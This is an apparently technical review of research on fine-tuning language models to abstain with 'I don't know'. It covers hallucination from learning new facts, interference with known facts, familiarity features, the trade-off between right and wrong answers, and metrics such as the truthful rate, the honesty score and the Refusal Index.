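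This doesn't establish whether the model detects its own lack of knowledge or just the obscurity of the subject.

The fallback also appeared when Kang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When a refusal also scored −3, refusing could never beat guessing, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. The model refused those questions when a refusal scored 0. In that case, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3 points on average, which is better than refusing only when *p* is above 0.6.

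Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models, which score other models' answers. If the unfamiliar training examples contained only correct answers, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, and if they contained only wrong answers, it gave them low scores. Kang and colleagues later used this result to reduce errors in generated biographies. The short-answer experiments all used one 2023 model. They also note that their explanation fits wholly unfamiliar questions better than half-familiar ones.

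### New facts are slow to learn and harmful once learned

A fallback for unfamiliar questions explains why a model guesses at things it doesn't know, but not why it would start to fail on things it does know. Gekhman and colleagues found that this also happens if training goes on long enough.

They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, each paired with its correct answer. They trained the model for up to 50 epochs (passes through the set), by which time it could reproduce every training answer. The model learned the Known examples much faster than the Unknown ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and then declined as it learned the rest.

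A higher share of Unknown examples also meant fewer Known ones, which could by itself have lowered accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the Unknown examples and trained again on the rest. When they stopped training when accuracy peaked, deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets did worse than models trained on the Known examples alone, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

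They summarised the relationship with a linear model:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_kn / |D|) − 8.3 · (N_unk / |D|)

Here N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, |D| is the size of the training set, and accuracy is a percentage. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86). If half of the training set is Unknown, learning all of the Unknown examples should lower test accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the experiment with such a set, test accuracy fell from an early peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of training, which is also 4.2 points.

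That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gekhman and colleagues fitted the equation to the same runs. They also measured each model after every epoch, and successive measurements of one model are far from independent. The deletion experiment is better evidence that the Unknown examples caused the harm.

The most extreme case was a model trained only on Unknown examples. At the early peak, it correctly answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions, which the starting model had got right with all ten prompts. After 50 epochs, it got only 55.8% right. Training on Unknown examples also somewhat reduced accuracy on seven kinds of question that were absent from training. The coefficients for these were 3.2 and −3.0, less than half as large as those for the kinds in training, with an R² of 0.95. Learning where obscure towns are could therefore make the model worse at naming the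 founders of organisations.

Relabelling unknown facts with "I don't know" should avoid most of this, since the model then has no new facts to store. Gekhman and colleagues found that with relabelled examples, accuracy on the questions the model answered no longer fell late in training.

### Why old facts suffer

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that were not based on its knowledge. A later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), favours a different explanation.

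Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 facts that each model reliably knew and 8,000 that it didn't, then tested it on other facts that it reliably knew. In the main experiments, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

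The model might have picked up a habit of guessing, run short of storage, or confused the new facts with similar old ones. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names recombined from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". For two intermediate groups, they replaced one or two pieces of a name with random characters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each group were to those of real cities, with 1 meaning that the representations pointed in the same direction. This table gives the results for 10,000 new facts.

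| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

With a million new facts, the fall was 39 points for name-like places and at most 4 for random identifiers. Limited storage can't easily explain this difference, because the model learned the same number of facts in both cases.

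Kaplan and colleagues offer a simple model of the interference. They treat the network as a memory in which a vector *k* represents each subject and a vector *u* represents each answer. Learning that a new place belongs to country *a* changes the score of country *y* for an old place by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors overlap. If the two places have unrelated representations, the last factor is near zero and the old answer is safe. Bergadena's representation is close to Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. A real network is much messier than this, and the equation predicts only which facts should suffer more, not by how much.

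The results are evidence against a guessing habit as the main cause of lost facts, because all the models were trained on the same number of unknown facts with the same kind of answer. They aren't evidence against the blind guess, which concerns questions the model can't answer, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known. A model could also easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a city and limit its guessing habit to identifiers.

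Their remedy was self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a frozen copy, and continued training on known and unknown facts together. An extra term in the loss penalised the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. This reduced the 15-point fall to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. The problem also occurs when the training set contains more than bare facts. In a test with 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation.

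### Damaged memories or misdirected attention

Language models of this kind consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between words in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many of the facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, the model learned 94% of the new facts and held-out accuracy fell to 78%, just as in full training. When they trained only the attention layers, it learned 1% of the new facts and held-out accuracy stayed at 93%.

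Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also blame the feed-forward layers. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people, before they learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training data helped only partly. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network with no attention layers reproduced the main results.

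In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues taught a Qwen model the birth year, death year, degree subject and university of invented people. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of these known facts and facts about people absent from its earlier training. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model's attention to the person's name fell and it made more mistakes. To test whether attention played a causal role, they added a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers. This reduced errors on the affected type of fact and on real-world questions, which is evidence that it did. But on the real-world questions, attention to names fell even further under the penalty, so that loss can't fully explain the errors.

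Dang and colleagues also found that the arrangement of the unknown facts matters. When every example of one type, such as degree subjects, was unknown, accuracy on that type fell by more than half. With a few known examples of the same type, accuracy fell much more gradually. Ending training with known facts, amounting to 20% of the data, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. In one comparison, performance fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

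Fine-tuning on unknown facts makes some known facts harder to retrieve without erasing them from the weights. In *MoRFI* (2026), altering single internal features in models fine-tuned this way recovered many right answers. A better-performing comparison model had answered between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts correctly.

### A signal for familiar names

A model can use a fallback selectively only if something inside it distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a candidate in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if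 it got every fact wrong.

In all four categories, one feature was active mostly on known names and another mostly on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature.

Ferrando and colleagues then intervened in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, using 100 questions about unknown names. Increasing the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost all of them, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write to this feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Increasing the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one case it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter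 Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that similar interventions in Bielik, a Polish model, suppressed refusals as easily as they induced them.

These interventions show that the features can control refusals. They are weaker evidence that the features do so in normal use, because Ferrando and colleagues had to add a signal about twice as large as the model's usual activity at that point. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines the same two features in light of this distinction. Blocking the direction is a more natural test than amplifying it, and the fall in refusals when it was blocked suggests that the chat model relies on it to some extent.

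Increasing the unknown-name feature also made later layers attend less to the name, even when the model knew it. This might reconcile the conflicting results on attention. If fine-tuning changes how the feed-forward layers represent a name, that change could reduce attention to the name. None of these studies tested that sequence directly.

Refusal may also be the default. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews research on refusals, describes a circuit that produces a refusal unless features for known names suppress it. If the circuit responds to names, it should sometimes fail when the model recognises a person but doesn't know a particular fact about them, such as the title of a well-known researcher's first paper. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a more specific signal among questions that the chat models had attempted. The best feature in an earlier Gemma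 model distinguished a right answer from a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is useful but much less reliable than one would want for deciding when to refuse.

Fine-tuning can also damage such signals. In *SEAT* (2025), a model's internal activity initially differed between questions about facts it knew and facts it didn't. After ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, this difference disappeared, and the model confidently answered questions it would previously have refused. The two changes occurred together, but that doesn't prove one caused the other.

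We can still only infer how relabelling works inside the model. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, before Google had taught it to refuse. They concluded that chat training had repurposed an existing familiarity signal. Training on relabelled questions probably does the same, since connecting "I don't know" to an existing signal is an easy way to reduce the loss. To test this, one could fine-tune a model on sorted refusals, block the familiarity signal, and see whether the model then refuses as indiscriminately as the one trained on scattered refusals.

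## What happens to right answers, wrong answers and refusals?

Training a model to say "I don't know" removes many of its wrong answers and some of its right ones. In the best-known experiments of 2023 and 2024, the trained models answered between 6% and 22% of test questions wrongly, far fewer than before this training. But the share they answered correctly also fell, by roughly 7 to 26 percentage points. Most papers report accuracy only on the questions the model answered, which can rise sharply while the number of right answers falls. Converting each result into shares of all test questions shows the drop in both wrong and right answers.

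### Seven right answers for 35 wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on questions that were half Known and half Unknown, once with all the true answers and once with the Unknown half relabelled "I don't know". Trained on the true answers, the model attempted every test question and got 43.0% right. Trained on the relabelled data, it attempted 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is 36.3% of all the questions (58.7% × 61.8%).

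| Training answers | Training stopped | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | At the early peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Relabelled | At the early peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True | After 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| Relabelled | After 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the early peak, relabelling reduced right answers by 6.7 points and wrong answers by 34.6 points. If the model had refused the same number of questions at random, it would have answered only 25.2% right and still 33.5% wrong. If it had refused only questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it would have kept all its right answers (43.0%), and its accuracy on answered questions would have been 73.3%. Its actual accuracy on answered questions was 61.8%, about three-fifths of the way from random to perfect refusal.

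With relabelling, the longer training left accuracy on answered questions at 61.8% but lowered the model's answer rate from 58.7% to 55.6%. Right answers fell by 1.9 points and wrong answers by 1.2 points. Since accuracy didn't change, the extra refusals removed right and wrong answers in the same proportion as refusing at random would.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this on one model and one mixture, and they didn't break the refusals down by grade of knowledge. Only 36% of the whole collection was Unknown, so if the test set had the same mix, at least 5 of the 41 percentage points of refusals were for questions with some grade of Known, meaning the starting model could sometimes answer them.

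### Easier questions or better answers?

Zhang and colleagues got much higher accuracy with their replacement design but lost many more right answers. They tested LLaMA-7B on ParaRel questions from the same subject areas as the training questions. The model attempted 44.1% of them and got 86.0% of those right, so it answered 37.9% of all the questions correctly and 6.2% incorrectly. After ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers, the same model got 63.7% right and 36.3% wrong.

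Some of the refusals were clearly improvements. Lee Alvin DuBridge was a physicist, but when asked what field he worked in, the ordinary model answered music, while the relabelled one replied that it did not know. Both models correctly answered that Lion Air's headquarters are in Jakarta. But the relabelled model's share of questions answered correctly was 26 points lower, so it must have refused many questions that it could have answered correctly after ordinary training.

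The loss disappears if one compares the relabelled model with the starting model, LLaMA-7B, which got 37.8% right. But LLaMA-7B had not been trained to answer questions, and ordinary fine-tuning greatly improved its score. Relabelling loses most of this improvement because it removes the correct answer to every question the starting model missed, probably about three-fifths of the training set. For a developer who has the correct answers and must decide whether to relabel them, the relevant comparison is with the ordinary fine-tuned model.

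The starting model got 37.8% of all questions right, but 72.2% of the questions that the relabelled model attempted. The relabelled model got 86.0% of those right. The rise from 37.8% to 72.2% therefore comes from choosing which questions to attempt, and the rise from 72.2% to 86.0% comes from better answers.

Fine-tuning led the model to refuse about 16% of the questions it had previously got right and 80% of those it had got wrong. The starting model answered 37.8% of the whole test correctly. The relabelled model attempted 44.1% of the test, and the starting model had got 72.2% of those questions right, which accounts for 31.9 of the 37.8 points. The other 5.9 points came from questions that the relabelled model refused. The difference between the two refusal rates is strong evidence of selective refusal, at least on questions similar to those in training.

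On MMLU, LLaMA-7B attempted only 9.6% of the 2,439 test questions in its training subjects, or about 233, and refused the rest. It got 46.4% of those it attempted right, so it correctly answered 4.4% of the whole test, compared with 33.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. OpenLLaMA-3B attempted 5.8% and got 22.0% of them right, which is no better than guessing at random. LLaMA-13B attempted 42.5% and got 57.5% of them right, or 24.4% of the whole test.

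A refusal rate of 90% may be close to the right response for the smaller models. Before fine-tuning, they scored 21% and 27% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so they had almost no relevant knowledge. Disappointingly, the 3-billion-parameter model couldn't identify the few questions it might have had the knowledge to answer.

### Prompting or fine-tuning a chat model

Developers can also just tell a chat model to refuse when it doesn't know. Cheng and colleagues compared this with supervised fine-tuning, using Llama-2-7b-chat and TriviaQA. They counted a refusal as justified if the question was labelled unknown, meaning the starting model had failed it at least once in ten attempts.

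With the instruction alone, the model answered 37.4% of the questions correctly and made justified refusals on 29.6%. After fine-tuning, it answered 28.6% correctly and 6.0% incorrectly, made justified refusals on 46.2%, and refused another 19.2% that were labelled known. It refused 84% of the unknown questions and 43% of the known ones, and was right on 83% of those it answered.

For the prompted model, wrong answers and unjustified refusals together make up the remaining 33.1%. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) later gave the same model the same instruction and test questions. It got 37.0% right, got 21.7% wrong and refused 41.3%. The share of right answers nearly matches Cheng and colleagues' figure, so about 22 of the 33 points were probably wrong answers. Compared with prompting, fine-tuning therefore cut wrong answers from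 about 22% to 6%, but it also reduced right answers by about 9 points. Preference training, which Cheng and colleagues also tried, recovered most of that loss.

Fine-tuning in this experiment lowered the model's accuracy by about 25 points, from 54.0% to 28.57%. The 54.0% comes from Zhu and colleagues' own test of the original model, without the instruction to refuse. However, they write that accuracy fell from 45.05%, which would be a loss of about 16 points. That figure is the share of test questions that Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule labelled known, so it leaves out correct answers to questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

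Right answers can exceed the 45.05% that Cheng and colleagues call an upper bound, because their scoring counts any correct answer as right, even if the question was labelled unknown. The known questions that the fine-tuned model attempted made up only 25.8% of the test, yet it got 28.6% of the test right, so at least 2.8 points came from "unknown" questions. Some of the "justified" refusals likewise replaced answers that would have been right. If the starting model's accuracy was about 54%, it would have correctly answered roughly 9% of the test questions even though they were labelled unknown.

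A larger model, Llama-2-70b-chat, had a better balance after the same kind of fine-tuning. It answered 57.8% of the questions correctly and 8.7% incorrectly, and refused 33.5%. It knew more of the answers, and it also refused fewer of the questions it knew.

### What must a wrong answer cost?

Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*c*. A model with a share *R* of right answers and a share *W* of wrong ones then scores

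S = R − cW

If ordinary fine-tuning gives R₀ and W₀, and relabelling gives R₁ and W₁, then relabelling scores higher when

c > (R₀ − R₁) / (W₀ − W₁)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer removed. For PaLM 2-S at the early peak, this is 6.7/34.6, or about 0.19, so relabelling is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. For LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, it is 25.8/30.1, or 0.86, so relabelling is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly as much harm as a right answer does good.

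Random refusal also has a break-even value of *c*. It removes right and wrong answers in proportion to how common they are, so it helps when *c* is above R₀/W₀. The table compares the two break-even values and includes Zhu and colleagues' results for simple relabelling, which they ran on TriviaQA as a baseline for their own method.

| Model and test | Right and wrong, ordinary fine-tuning | Right and wrong, relabelling | Break-even cost | Break-even cost of random refusal |
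|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, EntityQuestions | 43.0%, 57.0% | 36.3%, 22.4% | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel | 63.7%, 36.3% | 37.9%, 6.2% | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 33.3%, 66.8% | 4.4%, 5.1% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 43.0%, 57.0% | 24.4%, 18.1% | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 48.6%, 44.5% | 41.3%, 18.3% | 0.28 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 55.0%, 38.1% | 45.4%, 13.2% | 0.39 | 1.44 |

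A low break-even cost doesn't by itself mean that the model refuses well, because a model that is usually wrong loses few right answers even if it refuses at random. LLaMA-7B has a lower break-even cost on MMLU than on ParaRel, but on MMLU it chooses which questions to refuse barely better than chance.

If relabelling loses *c* right answers for each wrong answer it avoids, that corresponds to a confidence target of *c*/(1 + *c*) under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. For PaLM 2-S the target is 16%. Of every 100 questions that relabelling turned into refusals, the ordinary model would on balance have got 16 right. Anyone who would rather have no answer than one with a 16% chance of being right should prefer the relabelled model. For LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, the figure is 46%, and fewer people would give up answers with that chance of being right.

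In Zhang and colleagues' ParaRel results, the exchange became less favorable as the models grew. The break-even point was 0.74 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.86 for the 7-billion one and 1.02 for the 13-billion one. All three attempted about 44% of the questions, but the larger models got more right after ordinary fine-tuning, so they had more right answers to lose.

Here, unlike before, relabelling looks better when compared with ordinary fine-tuning than with the untouched chat model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama 3 8B's share of right answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%. Compared with the untouched chat model, relabelling removed 20.0 points of wrong answers but also 21.4 points of right ones, so it breaks even only if a wrong answer does 1.07 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The chat model is the fairer comparison, because a developer who starts with a capable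 one can leave it alone.

The calculation assumes that every refusal is worth nothing and every wrong answer does equal harm. In a pub quiz, *c* is zero and refusing never helps. For a question about a drug dose, *c* might be in the hundreds, and relabelling would come out ahead in every row of the table.

### Scores that rise with refusals

Researchers usually want a single number for ranking models, and they have proposed several. The invented test from the first section illustrates how these scores work. The starting model gets 40 of 100 questions right. The fine-tuned model gets 34 right and 16 wrong, and refuses the other 50, including 6 that the starting model got right. This table adds a model that refuses every question.

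| Score | Starting model | After fine-tuning | Coin toss | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful rate | 40% | 78% | 50% | 60% |
| F-score | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Honesty score | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues' main measure is the truthful rate, the share of right answers plus the share of justified refusals. In the invented example, a model that refuses everything scores 60%, higher than the starting model's 40%. Refusing everything would also score well on the real tests. On TriviaQA, it would score 54.95%, about the same as the untrained model would get by answering every question. On Natural Questions, a harder collection that they used as an out-of-domain test, it would score 75.35%, higher than the 72.30% of their best trained model.

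The truthful rate also counts a needless "I don't know" as being as bad as a falsehood, because it equals 100% minus the percentages of wrong answers and unjustified refusals. It depends on the knowledge threshold too. With a stricter threshold, more questions count as unknown, so some unjustified refusals become justified even though the model behaves the same. Truthful rates measured at different thresholds are therefore not comparable.

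The F-score, which OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark uses, has the opposite bias. It is the harmonic mean of the overall correct rate *R* and the accuracy on answered questions, which simplifies to 2*R*/(2 − *F*), where *F* is the share of refusals. A model that refuses everything scores zero. The starting model in the example scores 0.40 with 60 wrong answers, and removing 44 of them while losing 6 right ones raises the score only to 0.45.

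### Comparing each question before and after

Yang and colleagues follow each question through the training, and so measure the two kinds of mistaken response separately. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and refuses afterwards. In the invented test this is 6 out of 40, or 0.15. Their prudence score covers the questions that the model failed or refused before and still doesn't answer correctly. It is the share of these that the model now refuses, here 44 out of 60, or 0.73. The honesty score combines them:

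Honesty = ½ · [prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness)]

The fine-tuned model has an honesty score of 0.79. A model that refuses everything scores 1 on both prudence and over-conservativeness, which gives it an honesty score of 0.5. A model that never refuses scores 0 on both and also gets 0.5. A model that refuses at random gets 0.5 too. Unlike the truthful rate, the honesty score can't be raised just by refusing more.

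It misses right answers that become wrong. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models, both trained from a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions previously right: now right, wrong, refused | 30, 10, 10 | 25, 10, 15 |
| Questions previously wrong: now right, wrong, refused | 0, 10, 40 | 5, 5, 40 |
| Total right | 30 | 30 |
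| Total wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Honesty score | 0.800 | 0.794 |

Model 2 seems better, since it gives as many right answers and fewer wrong ones, but its honesty score is slightly lower. It refuses more questions that were previously answered correctly, and the score excludes the five questions it newly answers correctly rather than counting them in its favor. Yang and colleagues knew about this limitation, so they also reported accuracy separately. The truthful rate is 0.70 for both models under Cheng and colleagues' definition, though Zhu and colleagues list it as 0.80 and 0.75.

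As an alternative, Zhu and colleagues propose the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They plot each model as a point, with right answers on one axis and wrong answers on the other, and draw a line from the origin through the starting model. Refusing at random moves a model along this line towards the origin. Moving off the line, towards more right answers and fewer wrong ones, means that the refusals are selective or that the answers have improved. The score is the area of the triangle formed by the origin, the starting model and the trained model, divided by the largest area possible. Working out the areas gives

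THS = R₁ − W₁ · (R₀ / W₀)

where R₀ and W₀ now refer to the starting model. This is the same kind of score as R − *c*W above, with *c* set to the cost at which random refusal breaks even. The starting model, a coin toss and a model that refuses everything therefore all score zero. In the invented test, the fine-tuned model gets 34 − 16 × 40/60, or about 23 points out of 100.

The drawback of this score is that the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the starting model, not on the harm the answer does. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B Chat, which starts with 54.0% right answers, loses 1.17 points for each wrong answer, while Llama 3 8B Instruct, which starts with 66.8%, loses 2.01. After relabelling, Llama 3 gives more right answers than Llama 2 (45.4% against 41.3%) and fewer wrong ones (13.2% against 18.3%), but it gets a lower score (18.8 against 19.7). The score is therefore misleading for comparing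 different models, though it is useful for comparing ways of training the same one.

### Ranking answers by confidence

A model that gives a degree of confidence with each answer needs another kind of score. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their padding design, in which the model always answers, by average precision. To compute this, one sorts the answers from most to least confident. For each *k*, precision P(k) is the share of the top *k* answers that are right, and recall Q(k) is the share of all the right answers that appear in the top *k*. Then

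AP = Σₖ [Q(k) − Q(k−1)] · P(k)

Recall rises only when the next answer is right, so AP is the mean of the precision at each right answer's position. If four answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. If the wrong one comes first, AP is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.64.

On the ParaRel questions, training on "sure" and "unsure" barely improves AP. LLaMA-7B scored 93.6 with this training and 93.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinarily fine-tuned model got 63.7% of the questions right, and putting its answers in random order would give an AP close to that, so 93.3 is very good. It apparently had a usable signal of which answers to trust, even though it never produced a refusal. On MMLU, training on "sure" and "unsure" raised LLaMA-13B's AP from 51.9 to 68.9, but LLaMA-7B gained less than a point.

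Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking an ordinary fine-tuned model's answers by how often ten samples agreed. This scored 87.9 for LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, compared with 94.4 for R-Tuning-U, the variant that learns uncertainty during training. They were surprised that learned uncertainty beat uncertainty measured on the test questions. But the ordinary model scored 93.3 without this ranking, so on this test most of the gap seems to come from the weakness of ranking by agreement. Ten samples can give only ten levels of agreement, which leaves many answers tied.

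AP also doesn't measure how many answers are right. A model with 10 right answers out of 100 gets a perfect score if those 10 are ranked at the top, the same score as a model that gets all 100 right.

### Do models refuse the right questions?

Most of these scores change when a model becomes more or less willing to refuse, even if it is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out to measure that ability separately in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if both probabilities put the questions in the same order, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

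One run of a test shows only whether the model refused, not these probabilities. Pan and colleagues therefore use two runs. In the first, the model may refuse. In the second, they tell it to answer every question it refused. Each question then belongs to one of four groups, according to whether the model refused it at first and whether its eventual answer was wrong.

They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to err, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first score passes a threshold and errs when the second does. The overall refusal and error rates fix the two thresholds, so ρ is the only unknown, and they choose the value that best reproduces the sizes of the four groups. They then convert it to a rank correlation:

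Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose we forced the fine-tuned model in the invented test to answer the 50 questions it refuses, and it gave the same answers as the starting model. It would get 44 wrong. If refusals and errors were unrelated, we would expect 30 wrong answers, since 60% of all the answers are wrong. Getting 44 wrong requires a ρ of about 0.80, which gives an index of 0.78.

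Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA, and none came close to that. Five of them show the range.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 6% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 21% | 74% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 16% | 34% | 50% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 60% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 51% | 41% | 0.12 |

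GPT-4.1 gave almost four times as many right answers as Claude Sonnet 4 and ten times as many wrong ones. The index shows that Claude Sonnet 4's refusals matched its errors more closely, which could not be inferred from its high refusal rate alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 41% of the questions but chose which to refuse only slightly better than at random. The index does not measure usefulness, however. Claude 3.5 Haiku also scored 0.52, although it answered only 2% of the questions correctly and refused 93%.

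To check that the index doesn't simply follow the refusal rate, Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that encouraged different levels of caution. Across the prompts, the standard deviation averaged 22% of the mean for the F-score and 9% for the index. The more cautious prompts increased refusals and accuracy on answered questions, but hardly changed the index. Prompting moved the models along a fixed trade-off between right answers and refusals without improving it.

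Pan and colleagues didn't measure any model before and after "I don't know" training, so their results don't show whether relabelling helps. Zhang and colleagues' figures for LLaMA-7B on ParaRel give a rough estimate of about 0.83 for the index, if the starting model's answers are used in place of the second run. That is far above any result on SimpleQA, but the ParaRel test questions closely resembled the training questions, while SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for strong models.

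The index is also noisier than simpler scores. Pan and colleagues estimate that it needs about a quarter more questions than the F-score for the same stability. Its 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.19 to 0.37 for GPT-4.1, and the interval printed for Gemma 3 12B doesn't contain the estimate it belongs to. The index's rankings of models agreed only moderately across eight test settings, with a concordance of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings give about 0.25.

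Knowing more facts was not enough to make a model refuse well. Accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about 24% of the variation in the index, and Pan and colleagues found no strong relationship with model size. A model's developer was a better predictor of its score. Both Claude models and most of the Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy would predict, while the GPT-4.1, Gemini and GLM models scored lower. The pattern is fairly loose, based on 16 models from a handful of developers, but it suggests that differences in training affect how well a model's refusals match its errors.

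## Which choices in the training set decide how often the model refuses?

A developer can make a model refuse more often by putting more refusals in the training set. It is harder to increase refusals only on the questions the model would get wrong. Success depends largely on which training questions are paired with refusals.

### Stricter labels or just more refusals?

Cheng and colleagues made ten versions of their training set from the same questions and sampled answers, with knowledge thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. A higher threshold labels more questions unknown. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on these sets, higher thresholds led to more justified refusals and fewer right answers. The truthful rate also rose, and they concluded that a high threshold helps the model tell known questions from unknown ones. But they seem to have graded each model by its own training threshold, and truthful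 rates at different thresholds aren't comparable, so the rise is weak evidence that the model got better at telling them apart.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test, using scores based only on how each response changed during training. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the model refused more of the questions it had previously failed, but also more of those it had previously answered correctly.

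Neither experiment separates the effect of stricter labels from that of more refusals in the training set. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right in all ten samples, 25 right in some of them, and 30 right in none. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 moves the middle 25 questions into the unknown group. This changes which questions the model learns to refuse and raises the share of refusals from 30% to 55%. To separate the two effects, one could train a model for each threshold, using 30 known and 30 unknown questions each time, and compare the results.

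A simple model shows why the share should matter by itself. Suppose the model has only a noisy internal signal of whether it knows an answer. The odds that a training question with a given signal has a refusal as its response are

odds = s/(1 − s) × P(signal | unknown)/P(signal | known)

where *s* is the share of refusals in the training set. Consider a signal that is twice as common among known questions as among unknown ones. If half of the training set consists of refusals, the odds are 1 × 1/2, and the model should usually answer. If three-quarters are refusals, the odds are 3 × 1/2, or 1.5, and it should usually refuse. The labels are no stricter and the signal is the same, but the model now refuses.

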